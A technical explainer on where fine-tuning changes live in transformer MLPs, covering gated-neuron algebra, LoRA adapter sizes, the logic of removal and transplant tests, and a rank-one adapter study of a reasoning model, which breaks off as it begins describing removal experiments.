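# Middle-layer MLP gate and up projections in fine-tuned transformers

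## Transformer layers, low-rank adapters and tests of responsibility

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Nearly all current large language models are transformers. Developers first train such a model on a very large body of text, then usually fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller set of examples, so that it follows instructions, refuses dangerous requests, ranks search results or reasons at length before it answers. Full fine-tuning makes small changes to almost all of the model's weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which of these changes produce the new behaviour, as part of studying how a network's weights and internal activity lead to its outputs.

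One proposed answer is that the important changes are mostly in the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) of the middle layers, and within those MLPs mostly in two of the three weight matrices, the gate and up projections. Judging this proposal requires knowing what the matrices do, what form a fine-tuning change takes, and how much deleting or copying part of that change can establish.

### One transformer layer

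The model holds a vector for each token, and every part of the network reads from that vector and adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. A layer has two blocks, attention first and then the MLP. Each block takes a rescaled ("normalised") copy of the vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back:

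x ← x + Attention(norm(x))

x ← x + MLP(norm(x))

Because each block only adds to the token's vector, the vector at the end of the network is the sum of the starting vector and every block's output. Changing one block's weights can therefore change both what that block adds and the vector that all later blocks take as input.

Attention moves information between tokens using four matrices. The query and key projections turn each token's vector into a query and a key, and the match between one token's query and an earlier token's key determines how much the later token attends to the earlier one. The value projection extracts the content to move, and the output projection maps it back into the residual stream. Each layer runs many attention heads in parallel, each with its own queries. In many recent models, several heads share one set of keys and values, so the key and value matrices are much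 smaller than the query matrix.

The MLP works on each token separately. In most current models it is a gated MLP:

MLP(x) = W_down ( SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x) )

Here x is the normalised vector and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The gate and up projections both map x to a much larger width. The function SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) is close to zero for very negative z and close to z for large positive z. The down projection maps the product back to the width of the residual stream.

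Each entry of the wide vector is one MLP neuron. Its activation is its up output multiplied by SiLU of its gate output, so the gate controls how much of the up output passes through. If a neuron's gate output for some token is 2 and its up output is −3, SiLU(2) is about 1.76 and the activation is about −5.3. If the gate output were −4 and the up output were unchanged, SiLU would be about −0.07 and the activation about 0.2.

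*Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) writes the MLP's output as the sum of k_i v_i over all neurons. Here k_i = SiLU(gate_i · x) × (up_i · x) is neuron i's activation, and v_i is a fixed vector, the neuron's column of the down projection. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, also describe a neuron by its row of the gate matrix, its row of the up matrix and its column of the down matrix. The gate and up projections therefore determine when and how strongly a neuron fires, and the down projection determines what the firing adds to the residual stream.

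Not every transformer's MLP has a gate. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) put gated units into the MLP and compared several nonlinearities; the version with SiLU is called SwiGLU. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it, and Mistral's models do too. Gemma 2 has the same three matrices but uses a slightly different nonlinearity, GELU. Older designs have only two matrices, one in and one out, with a nonlinearity between them. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025) describes this design in GPT-2, and *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes it in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. These models have a single input matrix in place of gate and up, so an experiment on GPT-2 or Pythia can compare the MLP's input side with its output side but can't provide evidence about gates.

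### The weight update and LoRA

The weight update is ΔW = W − W₀, where W₀ is the weights before fine-tuning and W is the weights after. Adding ΔW to W₀ gives back the fine-tuned model exactly, so ΔW contains everything the model learned in fine-tuning. Locating a new behaviour therefore means finding which parts of ΔW produce it.

Full fine-tuning lets every entry of every matrix move. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed something far cheaper, on the hypothesis that the change a task needs has low rank. Their method (the name stands for low-rank adaptation) freezes the original matrix and trains two thin matrices beside it:

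W = W₀ + (α/r) B A

If the original matrix maps d_in numbers to d_out numbers, then A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns. The rank r is the number of independent directions the adapter can use. It is often 8 or 16 and sometimes only 1, while the full matrix has thousands of directions. The constant α scales the update. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified model.

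A rank-1 adapter consists of two vectors, A and B. It measures how much of the direction A is in its input, then adds B to the output in proportion. On a gate or up projection, A is a direction in the residual stream and B has one number per neuron. On a down projection, A has one number per neuron and B is the direction that the adapter adds to the residual stream.

LoRA can be applied to any weight matrix, but Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices and froze the MLPs, for simplicity and to save parameters. They left the MLPs to future work. Their choice is therefore not evidence that adapters work better on attention matrices. Many later studies adapt all seven projections (query, key, value, output, gate, up and down). For example, *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification* (Maheshwari and Raina, 2026) does this with Llama-3.2-1B, at the unusually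 high rank of 180.

### How large each part is

The projections differ a lot in size, and this matters for any comparison between them. Take Qwen2-7B, an open model from Alibaba. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2 Technical Report*, give it 28 layers, a residual stream of 3,584 dimensions and an MLP width of 18,944. It has 28 query heads of size 128 but only 4 key and value heads, so that its keys and values have 512 dimensions. Its successor Qwen2.5-7B has the same dimensions, as *Reviser* (2026) records. An adapter of rank r has r × (d_in + d_out) parameters, which gives the following for each layer:

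| Projection | Input → output | Weights in the matrix | Adapter parameters per unit of rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 3,584 → 3,584 | 12.8 million | 7,168 |
| Key | 3,584 → 512 | 1.8 million | 4,096 |
| Value | 3,584 → 512 | 1.8 million | 4,096 |
| Output | 3,584 → 3,584 | 12.8 million | 7,168 |
| Gate | 3,584 → 18,944 | 67.9 million | 22,528 |
| Up | 3,584 → 18,944 | 67.9 million | 22,528 |
| Down | 18,944 → 3,584 | 67.9 million | 22,528 |

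At equal rank, the three MLP adapters have the same number of parameters, because the down projection swaps the input and output dimensions of the gate and up projections. Comparing either the gate or the up adapter with the down adapter is therefore fair in terms of parameter count, but the gate and up adapters together have twice as many parameters as the down adapter.

Attention adapters are much smaller. In this model, the four of them happen to total exactly 22,528 parameters, the size of one MLP adapter. Putting rank-8 adapters on all the MLP and attention matrices therefore gives the MLP side three times as many parameters. Raising the attention adapters to rank 24 would equalise the parameter counts but let them use three times as many directions in each matrix, so no setting equalises both parameter count and rank.

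With full fine-tuning, the imbalance is even larger. The MLP matrices hold 204 million of the 233 million matrix weights in a layer, or 87 percent. This partly reflects changing preferences in architecture. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) puts the ratio of MLP to attention weights in GPT-2 at two to one, and in Qwen2-7B it is about seven to one.

### Five tests of responsibility

Researchers have used five kinds of experiment to find the weights responsible for a behaviour that a fine-tuned model has but its base model lacks, given a score that measures the behaviour.

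A removal test deletes one part of the finished update, S, and measures how much of the behaviour disappears when the model runs with weights W₀ + ΔW − ΔW_S. A large drop shows that the behaviour depends on S when everything else is in place. It doesn't show that S is enough to produce the behaviour, or even that S has much to do with the behaviour specifically. The rest of the update was trained together with S, so removing S may make the model worse at everything. Testing the model on an unrelated control task helps to rule this out. A small drop is harder to interpret, because another part may be able to do the same job.

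A keep test, by contrast, deletes every part of the weight update except S, runs the model with weights W₀ + ΔW_S, and measures how much of the behaviour remains. A high score shows that S is sufficient, but a low score does not show that S is irrelevant, since S may only work together with another part. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, make the same distinction for experiments on activations, and warn that necessity and sufficiency are usually not complements and that neither implies the other.

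If a study divides an update into only an attention part and an MLP part, removing the attention part leaves the same model as keeping only the MLP part. One run therefore serves as the removal test for attention and the keep-only test for the MLP. With a finer division, the two tests produce different models. In a 28-layer model, removing the update to layer 12 leaves updates in 27 layers, while keeping only the update to layer 12 leaves an update in one.

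In a placement test, the experimenter trains adapters on only some matrices or layers, repeats the training with other choices, and compares the results, rather than dissecting a finished update. This shows where the task *can* be learned. It is much weaker evidence of where unrestricted training would have learned it, because training adapts whichever weights it is allowed to change. Adapters on the attention matrices alone could reach full performance even if an ordinary fine-tune would have learned the task almost entirely in the MLPs. Differences in adapter size also confound placement tests more than the other tests, and a learning rate that suits one placement may not suit another.

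In a weight transplant, the experimenter copies selected weights from the fine-tuned model into the base model and checks for the behaviour. For whole matrices this is the same as the keep test, since W₀ plus part of ΔW is the base model with some fine-tuned matrices in it. The term is more common for models that went through full fine-tuning, and the selection can be as small as one neuron or one attention head. The method is limited because the transplanted weights receive the *base* model's inputs. If a fine-tuned matrix in layer 20 responds to a signal that the fine-tuned layer 10 produces, copying layer 20 alone will not reproduce the behaviour.

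In an activation transplant, the experimenter runs both models on the same input and replaces some of the base model's activations with the corresponding ones from the fine-tuned model, leaving the weights unchanged. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) introduced this procedure as cross-model activation patching. If the behaviour appears, the copied activations carry enough information to cause it in the base model. But they also carry the effects of every changed weight upstream. In the extreme case, copying the residual stream after the last layer reproduces the fine-tuned model's behaviour almost perfectly, whichever weights were responsible.

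Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difficulty with a hypothetical circuit in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the combination and promotes "Prize". Copying the neuron's output from a run on the real phrase into a run on random words restores "Prize". Copying only the head's output does not, because the neuron also needs "Peace" in its input. A researcher who ran only these two tests would credit the neuron and miss the head, though the circuit cannot work without the head.

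A weight transplant and an activation transplant can identify different parts of a model without either being wrong. *Weight Patching* (2026) attributes such disagreements to the difference between the weights where a behaviour originates and the later components that gather and route the signal. That seems the right default interpretation, although it makes it harder to say what would count as a real conflict between the two methods.

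The results of all five tests also depend on the inputs and the score. A part that appears to have no effect on grade-school arithmetic may be essential for competition problems.

### A toy network with two redundant parts

A small example shows how far removal and keep tests can disagree. Suppose a network has one input x, which is 1 when the prompt calls for the new behaviour and 0 otherwise. Its two neurons have activations w₁x and w₂x, and it shows the behaviour when their sum reaches a threshold. Both weights are 0 in the base model and fine-tuning sets both to 1, so the update has two parts. The table gives the result for x = 1.

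| Parts of the update present | Sum | Behaviour if the threshold is 1 | Behaviour if the threshold is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| w₁ only | 1 | Yes | No |
| w₂ only | 1 | Yes | No |
| Neither | 0 | No | No |

With the threshold at 1, the parts are redundant, so removing either w₁ or w₂ alone changes nothing. A researcher who relied on removal would conclude that neither part matters, but the last row shows that this is wrong. In the keep test, each part is fully sufficient on its own. With the threshold at 2, both parts appear essential in the removal test and worthless in the keep test. The update is the same at both thresholds, and the results differ only because the rest of the network uses the sum differently.

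Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability methods which remove one component at a time systematically miss redundant causes, and that trained networks contain a lot of redundancy. He recommends testing in both directions, switching components off where they are active and on where they are not. Removing components in combination would also work in principle, but a model with 28 layers and seven projections per layer has 196 components, which can be combined in about 10^59 ways.

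Fully simultaneous redundancy is probably less common in practice than the toy network suggests. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model, and that several causes of one effect will often add up, so that removing any of them measurably reduces the effect. A weaker form is well documented. When researchers disable an attention head, another head sometimes takes over its job, but only partially. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a result in which the backup made up about 70 percent of the lost effect, leaving 30 percent for a removal test to detect. A removal test that finds a small effect may therefore be underestimating a large one, and ranking parts by removal alone will underrate parts that have backups.

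### The hypothesis as three claims

In *Hedonic Neurons*, Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues (2025) argue from inspecting LoRA updates that new features concentrate in the MLPs of the middle layers. Their wording combines two ideas, and the version of the hypothesis that specifies gate and up projections adds a third. It is better to consider the three separately.

1. MLP over attention: the part of the update in the MLP matrices carries more of the new behaviour than the part in the attention matrices.
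2. Gate and up over down: within the MLPs, the updates to the gate and up projections carry more of it than the update to the down projection.
3. Middle over early and late: the update in the central half of the network's depth carries more of it than the update in the first and last quarters together. In a 28-layer model the central half is layers 8 to 21, counting from 1.

"Carries" has to mean something measurable, so each claim means something different under each test. The MLP could well win a keep test and lose a placement test. "Middle" is also imprecise. Chowdhury and colleagues trained adapters on the MLPs of layers 7 to 14 in three 32-layer models, and those layers are all in the first half of the network. One of the three models, Pythia-6.9B, has no gate projection, so its results can't be evidence for or against the claim about gate and up projections.

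MLPs can also contribute more than attention, and middle layers more than the other layers, without middle-layer MLPs being the largest contributor. Suppose that contributions add, and that MLPs contribute 30 percent of the behaviour in the early layers, 25 percent in the middle and 5 percent in the late ones, while attention contributes the other 40 percent, all of it in the middle. MLPs then account for 60 percent of the behaviour and middle layers for 65 percent, but middle-layer MLPs account for only 25 percent, less than early MLPs and much less than middle-layer attention. Evidence about MLPs in general and middle layers in general is therefore no substitute for testing middle-layer MLPs directly.

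Parameter count gives a baseline for such a test. In Qwen2-7B, the gate and up projections of the central 14 layers hold 29 percent of the weights in the attention and MLP matrices. If every projection gets an adapter of equal rank, they hold exactly 25 percent of the adapter parameters, so they would carry about a quarter of the new behaviour if it were spread evenly across those parameters.

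## How changes to the gate, up and down projections alter a neuron

Equally large updates to a neuron's gate and up weights can have very different effects, and an update to the down projection acts in a third way. Much of this follows from the MLP formula alone.

Take one neuron on one token. Let g be its gate output and u its up output, so that its activation is a = SiLU(g)u, and suppose for now that the token's vector x stays the same. Fine-tuning changes the gate weights by Δw_gate and the up weights by Δw_up, which shifts g by Δg = Δw_gate · x and u by Δu = Δw_up · x. The activation then changes by exactly

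Δa = [SiLU(g + Δg) − SiLU(g)] u + SiLU(g) Δu + [SiLU(g + Δg) − SiLU(g)] Δu

The three terms are the effect of the gate change alone, the effect of the up change alone, and a cross term that appears only when both change. For small changes the cross term is negligible and

Δa ≈ SiLU′(g) u Δg + SiLU(g) Δu

where SiLU′(z) = σ(z)(1 + z(1 − σ(z))) is the slope of SiLU and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The effect of a gate change therefore depends on the up output, and the effect of an up change depends on the gate.

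| Start | Change | New activation | Exact change | Small-change estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 1, u = 2 (a = 1.46) | Add 1 to g | 3.52 | +2.06 | +1.86 |
| | Add 1 to u | 2.19 | +0.73 | +0.73 |
| | Add 1 to both | 5.28 | +3.82 | +2.59 |
| g = −4, u = 2 (a = −0.14) | Add 1 to u | −0.22 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| | Add 1 to g | −0.28 | −0.14 | −0.11 |
| | Add 5 to g | 1.46 | +1.61 | −0.53 |

When g rises from 1 to 2 and u rises from 2 to 3, the cross term accounts for 1.03 of the total change of 3.82.

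### Open and closed gates

The gate change has the larger effect in the top half of the table only because u is larger than g there. With g = 2 and u = 1, adding 1 to the gate output raises the activation by 1.10, while adding 1 to the up output raises it by 1.76. Once the gate is well open, SiLU(g) is close to g, so the activation is roughly gu and the two projections are nearly interchangeable. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that strong activations mostly come from this regime, with g positive and u about equally often positive or negative. So there's no general reason to expect gate updates to matter more than up updates in neurons that already fire strongly. However, an up change can push u through zero, which makes the neuron subtract its output vector from the residual stream instead of adding it. A gate change can also reverse the sign, but only weakly, because SiLU never falls below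 about −0.28.

When the gate is closed, changes to the projections have very different effects. At g = −4, doubling the up output barely moves the activation, while a large enough gate change opens the neuron. The small-change estimate for that gate change has the wrong sign, because SiLU does not rise steadily. *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which proposed the function, notes that it falls to a minimum near z = −1.28 and then rises. Gradient descent follows the local slope, so if a larger activation would reduce the loss on this token, the slope at g = −4 and u = 2 pushes the gate further shut. Within a layer's MLP, only a gate update can open a closed neuron, but gradient descent will have difficulty reaching that change from a deeply closed gate unless the same neuron's gate is less closed on other training tokens.

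Wide-open gates may be rare. Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, trained small language models and measured their gates. In a model with 9 million parameters, 2.7 percent of gate values exceeded about 0.88, and these supplied 34 percent of the gates' total output, measured as squared magnitude. In a model with 30 million parameters, the figures were 5.0 and 51 percent. For all other gate values, SiLU(g) is below 0.63, so a change in u reaches the neuron's output much reduced. Most fine-tuning studies use models hundreds of times larger, where the proportions may differ.

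A neuron's gate and up weights also tend to respond to different input directions. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared the weight vectors of neurons in 12 models and found that the gate and up vectors are close to orthogonal in most of them. In several neurons they inspected, the two vectors were orthogonal but matched the same concept, which they call double checking. If the gate vector is (1, 0) and the up vector is (0, 1), the neuron has a clearly positive activation only when both coordinates of the input are positive. This region is a quarter of the plane, whereas a single vector would cover half. The gate and up projections each set one edge of the region, so fine-tuning either projection moves its edge.

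Some neurons break this pattern, and the product matters most in these. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) studies the extremely large values that a few tokens carry in the residual stream of Llama 2 7B, and traces them to MLPs near the start and end of the network. Certain neurons in those MLPs have almost parallel gate and up vectors, and SiLU changes its input very little, so the activation grows as the square of the input's match with one direction. Doubling both g and u from 10 to 20 raises their product from 100 to 400, and the cross term accounts for 100 of the 300 gained. These are a handful of neurons in a pretrained model, so we can't infer from them how often fine-tuning uses the cross term.

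### What a down-projection change can do

A neuron contributes av to the residual stream, where v is its column of the down projection, so changing v by Δv changes the contribution by aΔv. In the example above, a column change of length 1 shifts the output by 1.46 when g = 1 and by only 0.14 when g = −4. A down-projection update can change what an active neuron adds to the residual stream, but it can't make an inactive neuron active.

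Most neurons are nearly inactive on any given token. *Prox* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) dropped the weakest 70 percent of MLP activations on each token. In most of the models tested, this raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by less than 3 percent. A down-projection update probably acts mainly through the remaining 30 percent, which differ from token to token.

If the activation and the column both change, the contribution changes by

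Δa v + a Δv + Δa Δv

Suppose a gate update opens a neuron that had been closed, and a down update makes that neuron write something new. The new content is almost entirely in the ΔaΔv term, so it appears only when both updates are present, as in the toy network with its threshold at 2.

Some changes to a neuron can be stored in either its up or its down weights. Multiplying the up weights by 1.1 has the same effect as multiplying the down column by 1.1, because SiLU(g) · (1.1u) · v = SiLU(g) · u · (1.1v). Gerstner and Schütze note a related symmetry, that flipping the sign of both the up and down vectors leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. Gate updates have no such equivalent because SiLU isn't linear. When a study finds that the up update matters more than the down update, part of the difference may therefore come from where the optimiser happened to store a change in the neuron's strength.

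All of this assumed a fixed x, but in a fine-tuned model the earlier layers have usually changed too. The gate output then shifts by

Δg = Δw_gate · x + w_gate · Δx + Δw_gate · Δx

so neurons can open even if their own gate weights never moved. A down-projection update in layer 10 can't open neurons in layer 10, but it can open them in layer 11 and beyond.

### One rank-one adapter in each place

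A rank-one adapter makes the contrast between the projections sharper. Write s = A · x for what an adapter on the gate or up projection measures, so that it shifts neuron i's gate or up output by sB_i, and h for the vector of neuron activations that a down adapter takes as input. Leaving out the constant scale factor, the three adapters change the MLP's output as follows:

- Gate: Σ [SiLU(g_i + sB_i) − SiLU(g_i)] u_i v_i
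- Up: s Σ SiLU(g_i) B_i v_i
- Down: (A · h) B

The down adapter always pushes the residual stream along the same line, B. The gate and up adapters add a fixed pattern across the neurons, but its effect on the output depends on which gates are open and, for the gate adapter, also on the up outputs. A single gate or up adapter can therefore push the residual stream in different directions on different tokens.

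In this example, two neurons have u = 2 and B = 1, with g = 1 for the first and g = −4 for the second. An up adapter changes their activations by 0.73 and −0.07 at s = 1, and by exactly five times as much at s = 5. A gate adapter changes them by 2.06 and −0.14 at s = 1, but by 10.51 and 1.61 at s = 5, because the second neuron's gate value has risen from −4 to 1. A stronger signal therefore changes the direction of the gate adapter's effect on the MLP's output, as well as its size.

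A down adapter can respond to combinations of features that no single direction in x would pick out, because A · h is a weighted sum of nonlinear activations (18,944 of them in Qwen2-7B). Its effect is simple, since it only adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the MLP's output. A gate or up adapter responds to a linear function of x, but its effect can be more complex because it can change how many neurons activate. Which adapter is more useful depends on whether the task needs a new response to something the neurons already detect.

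Chowdhury and colleagues observe that low-rank updates to the gate and up projections introduce few new directions but spread them over so many neurons that inspecting the weights reveals no obvious structure. The weights are also hard to interpret because, under the formulas, even a large entry in B may have no effect on a token where that neuron's gate is closed.

### Keys, values and the second input matrix

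Researchers first described this split between detecting and writing for MLPs without gates. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) expresses such an MLP as f(xKᵀ)V. Each row of K is a key that the input may match, and each row of V is the value that the layer adds when it does, scaled by the neuron's activation.

The test of this idea used a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer and ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero. Graduate students examined the 25 text fragments that most activated each of 160 randomly chosen keys, ten per layer. They found at least one recurring pattern for every key, and the patterns covered 65 to 80 percent of the fragments. Keys in layers 1 to 9 mostly matched surface features, such as a shared last word, while keys in later layers more often matched topics or meanings.

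The evidence about values was weaker. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a prediction of the next word and compared it with the word that followed the input that most strongly activated the corresponding key. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers. In later layers they matched only up to 3.5 percent of the time, though this was still far above the 0.0004 percent expected by chance. Typically 10 to 50 percent of a layer's neurons were active at once, and in at least 68 percent of examples the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual value. It is therefore reasonable to call the arithmetic a "memory," but a single value is seldom a stored answer.

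Gated MLPs add a second input matrix. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Noam Shazeer took gating from earlier work on convolutional networks and tried it in a 12-layer encoder-decoder model. He cut the width of the gated MLPs by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to keep the parameter count equal. After full pretraining, the log-perplexity (lower is better) was 1.677 with ReLU, 1.636 with SwiGLU and 1.633 with GEGLU. He offered no explanation for the improvement, crediting it to "divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* still describes the theoretical reasons for it as poorly understood.

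One of his variants multiplied the two projections without any nonlinearity and scored 1.648, achieving about 70 percent of SwiGLU's improvement over ReLU. Swapping the gate and up matrices in that variant doesn't change the output. Any difference in kind between gate updates and up updates in today's models must therefore come from SiLU, which departs most from a straight line where the gate is near zero or closed.

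The key-value vocabulary is still used for gated MLPs. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses it, and *Beyond Outliers* (2026), on compressing models by storing weights at lower precision, classes both the gate and up projections as "detectors". This terminology is fair to the extent that both matrices take the residual stream as input. But it obscures the fact that the up projection can't activate a neuron whose gate is closed, and that rescaling an up row (a "key") has the same effect as rescaling the corresponding down column (a "value").

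### Updating keys compared with updating values

In *Empirical Study on Updating Key-Value Memories in Transformer Feed-forward Layers*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether changing keys or values works better. They first edited facts in two models without gates, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, by training either the input matrix (the keys) or the output matrix (the values) of selected MLPs. An edit might, for example, make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Seattle.

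On GPT-J, with one counterfactual edit at a time, editing keys and editing values both succeeded every time, and the edits carried over to paraphrases 98 percent of the time. Editing keys was better at leaving unrelated facts unchanged, scoring 28.9 on this measure compared with 6.0 for values. It also had the better overall score in the five other editing experiments, by 2.5 to 11.5 points. This advantage isn't obvious from the algebra, since a changed key affects a neuron on every input that overlaps with the change, much as a changed value affects every input that activates the neuron. Both kinds of edit used the same learning rate and weight decay, and some of the gap may be because those settings suited keys better.

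Their second set of experiments is more relevant to gated MLPs. They trained LoRA adapters on one projection at a time in Llama2-7B, using a mixture of six language tasks, so the experiments compare adapter placements with equal parameter counts. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

| Adapter rank and model precision | Down ("value") | Gate ("key") | Up ("key") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 8 | 63.0 | 68.1 | 68.3 |
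| Rank 16 | 59.8 | 67.0 | 68.2 |
| Rank 8, 4-bit weights | 51.0 | 60.2 | 62.2 |
| Rank 16, 4-bit weights | 57.8 | 59.8 | 60.4 |

Gate and up adapters outscored down adapters in all four comparisons, but the scores are noisy. Doubling the rank of the down adapter lowered its average by 3 points at full precision and raised it by almost 7 with 4-bit weights. Adding attention adapters to the rank-8 gate adapter lowered the average from 68.1 to 63.5. On one of the tasks, sorting newsgroup posts by topic, the rank-8 down adapter had the highest score by more than 10 points at full precision. Qiu and colleagues used the same hyperparameters throughout and capped each dataset at 5,000 examples. When they instead trained on general instructions and tested on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, adapters on all three projections scored between 46.3 and 47.0. They caution that some of the differences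 may not be significant.

They suggest that changing how a model controls its knowledge may work better than changing the knowledge itself, but their results don't fit this well. If the advantage came from controlling when neurons fire, gate adapters should beat up adapters, because only the gate can open a closed neuron, but the up adapters were slightly ahead in every row. A more likely explanation is that a rank-8 down adapter can change a layer's MLP output in only eight directions, while gate and up adapters of the same rank have no such limit. If so, the gap between the up and down adapters should shrink as the rank rises. It shrank from 11.2 to 2.6 points with 4-bit weights but grew from 5.3 to 8.4 points at full precision.

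### Predictions for fine-tuned models

The algebra suggests that gate and up updates that respond to the same tokens should often achieve more together than the sum of their separate effects. This fits the finding that transplanting both restores most of an instruction-tuned model's behaviour. Training only the up projection should work wherever the relevant gates are already open, and it has taught models to refuse requests. A single down-projection adapter should be enough when the base model already detects the right situation and needs only a new response to it, and researchers have changed models' behaviour with such adapters.

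The formulas take g, u and the size of each update as given, so they don't determine which case is typical. That depends on how far fine-tuning moves each matrix in a particular trained model, and on whether the relevant gates are open on the tokens that matter. The formulas are also identical in every layer, so they give no reason to expect the important changes in the middle of the network.

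## Removing parts of a rank-one adapter for reasoning

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers usually create one by full fine-tuning, which makes the important changes hard to find among the rest. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) restricted the change by training rank-one adapters on all seven projections in each of the 64 layers of Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba. They then deleted adapters one at a time and in groups.

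In this model, each gate, up or down adapter has 32,768 parameters, as do the four attention adapters in a layer combined. The full set has about 8.4 million trainable parameters, less than 0.03 percent of the model's total. Three quarters of these trainable parameters are in the MLPs.

### Training data and benchmark scores

The training set, s1K-1.1, has 1,000 questions. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) selected them from a pool of 59,029, mostly by dropping any question that either of two Qwen2.5 models could already answer, then sampling across 50 subject areas and favouring questions with long solutions. Mathematics was the largest subject in the pool, and one of the two models was the 32B model that Ward and colleagues later adapted. DeepSeek R1 generated the reasoning traces, and an automatic grader judged 63 percent of them correct. Ward and colleagues trained on these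 traces for five epochs and compared the result with a full fine-tune.

The three benchmarks were AIME'24 (30 problems from an American high-school competition, used without their figures), MATH500 (500 competition problems) and GPQA-Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions). The share recovered is the adapter's gain over the base model divided by the full fine-tune's gain.

| Benchmark | Base model | Rank-one adapter | Full fine-tune | Share recovered |
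|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The recovery figures are imprecise. On AIME'24, the full fine-tune solved 18 problems, the adapter 15 and the base model 7, so one more or one fewer correct answer from the adapter would change its recovery by 9 percentage points. On GPQA-Diamond, the full fine-tune beat the adapter by only two questions. The table shows that a very small update can produce most of the improvement on these benchmarks, but not whether the adapter recovers more on science questions than on competition mathematics.

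### One number per adapted matrix

Once a rank-one adapter is trained, A and B are fixed, and only the number s = A · x varies from token to token. With three MLP adapters and four attention adapters in each of 64 layers, the model produces 192 + 256 = 448 such numbers per token. Together with the fixed vectors, they describe everything the adapters add. Only the scale and sign of each s are arbitrary. At rank 8, there would be eight numbers per matrix, and the choice of axes would also be arbitrary, because different pairs of A and B can give the same product.

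Ward and colleagues recorded these numbers over the training set and collected the 64 contexts where each was strongest. GPT-5-mini wrote an explanation of at most ten words for each direction and judged whether it had one clear meaning. As a baseline, they applied the same procedure to the first 60 neurons of each MLP in the unadapted model.

GPT-5-mini classified 22 percent of the adapter directions as having a single clear meaning, about the same share as for the neurons. The adapter directions responded more often than the neurons to answers, problem instructions, mathematical symbols and the language of reasoning. In examples that Ward and colleagues describe as cherry-picked, one direction activates on "Wait" and the punctuation around it, another on single-letter variables and exponents, and a third on the numbers that mark positions in the names of molecules.

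It isn't surprising that most directions have mixed meanings, since each matrix gets only one direction for everything the training requires of it. To separate the meanings, Ward and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the 448 numbers. This is a second, small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active features. If s is now the vector of all 448 numbers, it approximates

s ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

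where each d is a fixed pattern across the adapters, each f is the strength of that pattern on the current token, and almost all the f's are zero. Here the autoencoder kept an average of 16 features active per token. It started with eight times as many features as inputs, and about 2,000 remained after Ward and colleagues discarded those that never activated. A single feature can combine adapters from different layers and different kinds of matrix.

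GPT-5-mini judged 62 percent of these features to have a single clear meaning and another 22 percent to be broad but consistent. One feature responds to "Hmm" and similar signs of hesitation, another to "is" when it states an equality in a definition, and another to the formula for the volume of a sphere. Weighted by activation strength, the features mostly concern mathematical operators, numbers, formatting and the control of reasoning. Ward and colleagues caution that this categorisation is subjective and depends on the prompt's wording.

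Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, also found that much of what reasoning training changes has no obvious connection to reasoning. They trained a sparse module beside each MLP of a 28-layer base model to imitate the change that reasoning fine-tuning had made there. A language model classified about 48 percent of the resulting features as general language, 37 percent as technical content and only 9 percent as related to reasoning behaviour.

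These findings describe when a direction is active, but a direction can be active on "Wait" without causing the model to write it. Ward and colleagues tried to establish causation by steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction while the model runs to see whether its behaviour changes. They needed more than 50 times the normal activation to get a noticeable effect, and the model then tended to backtrack and write "Wait", among other things. They call the attempt inconclusive. Backtracking may simply be how a reasoning model responds to a large disturbance. But in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), Ward, Lin and colleagues found a direction in a base model's activations that made the corresponding reasoning model backtrack, though it didn't have this effect on the base model. Steering can therefore induce backtracking, and the failure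 may have more to do with the adapter directions, each of which is only one of 448 that normally act together.

### Removing all the MLP or attention adapters

The removal tests are better evidence of cause. In one, Ward and colleagues deleted either all the attention adapters or all the MLP adapters and reran the benchmarks. Each run also tests how well the remaining adapters work on their own.

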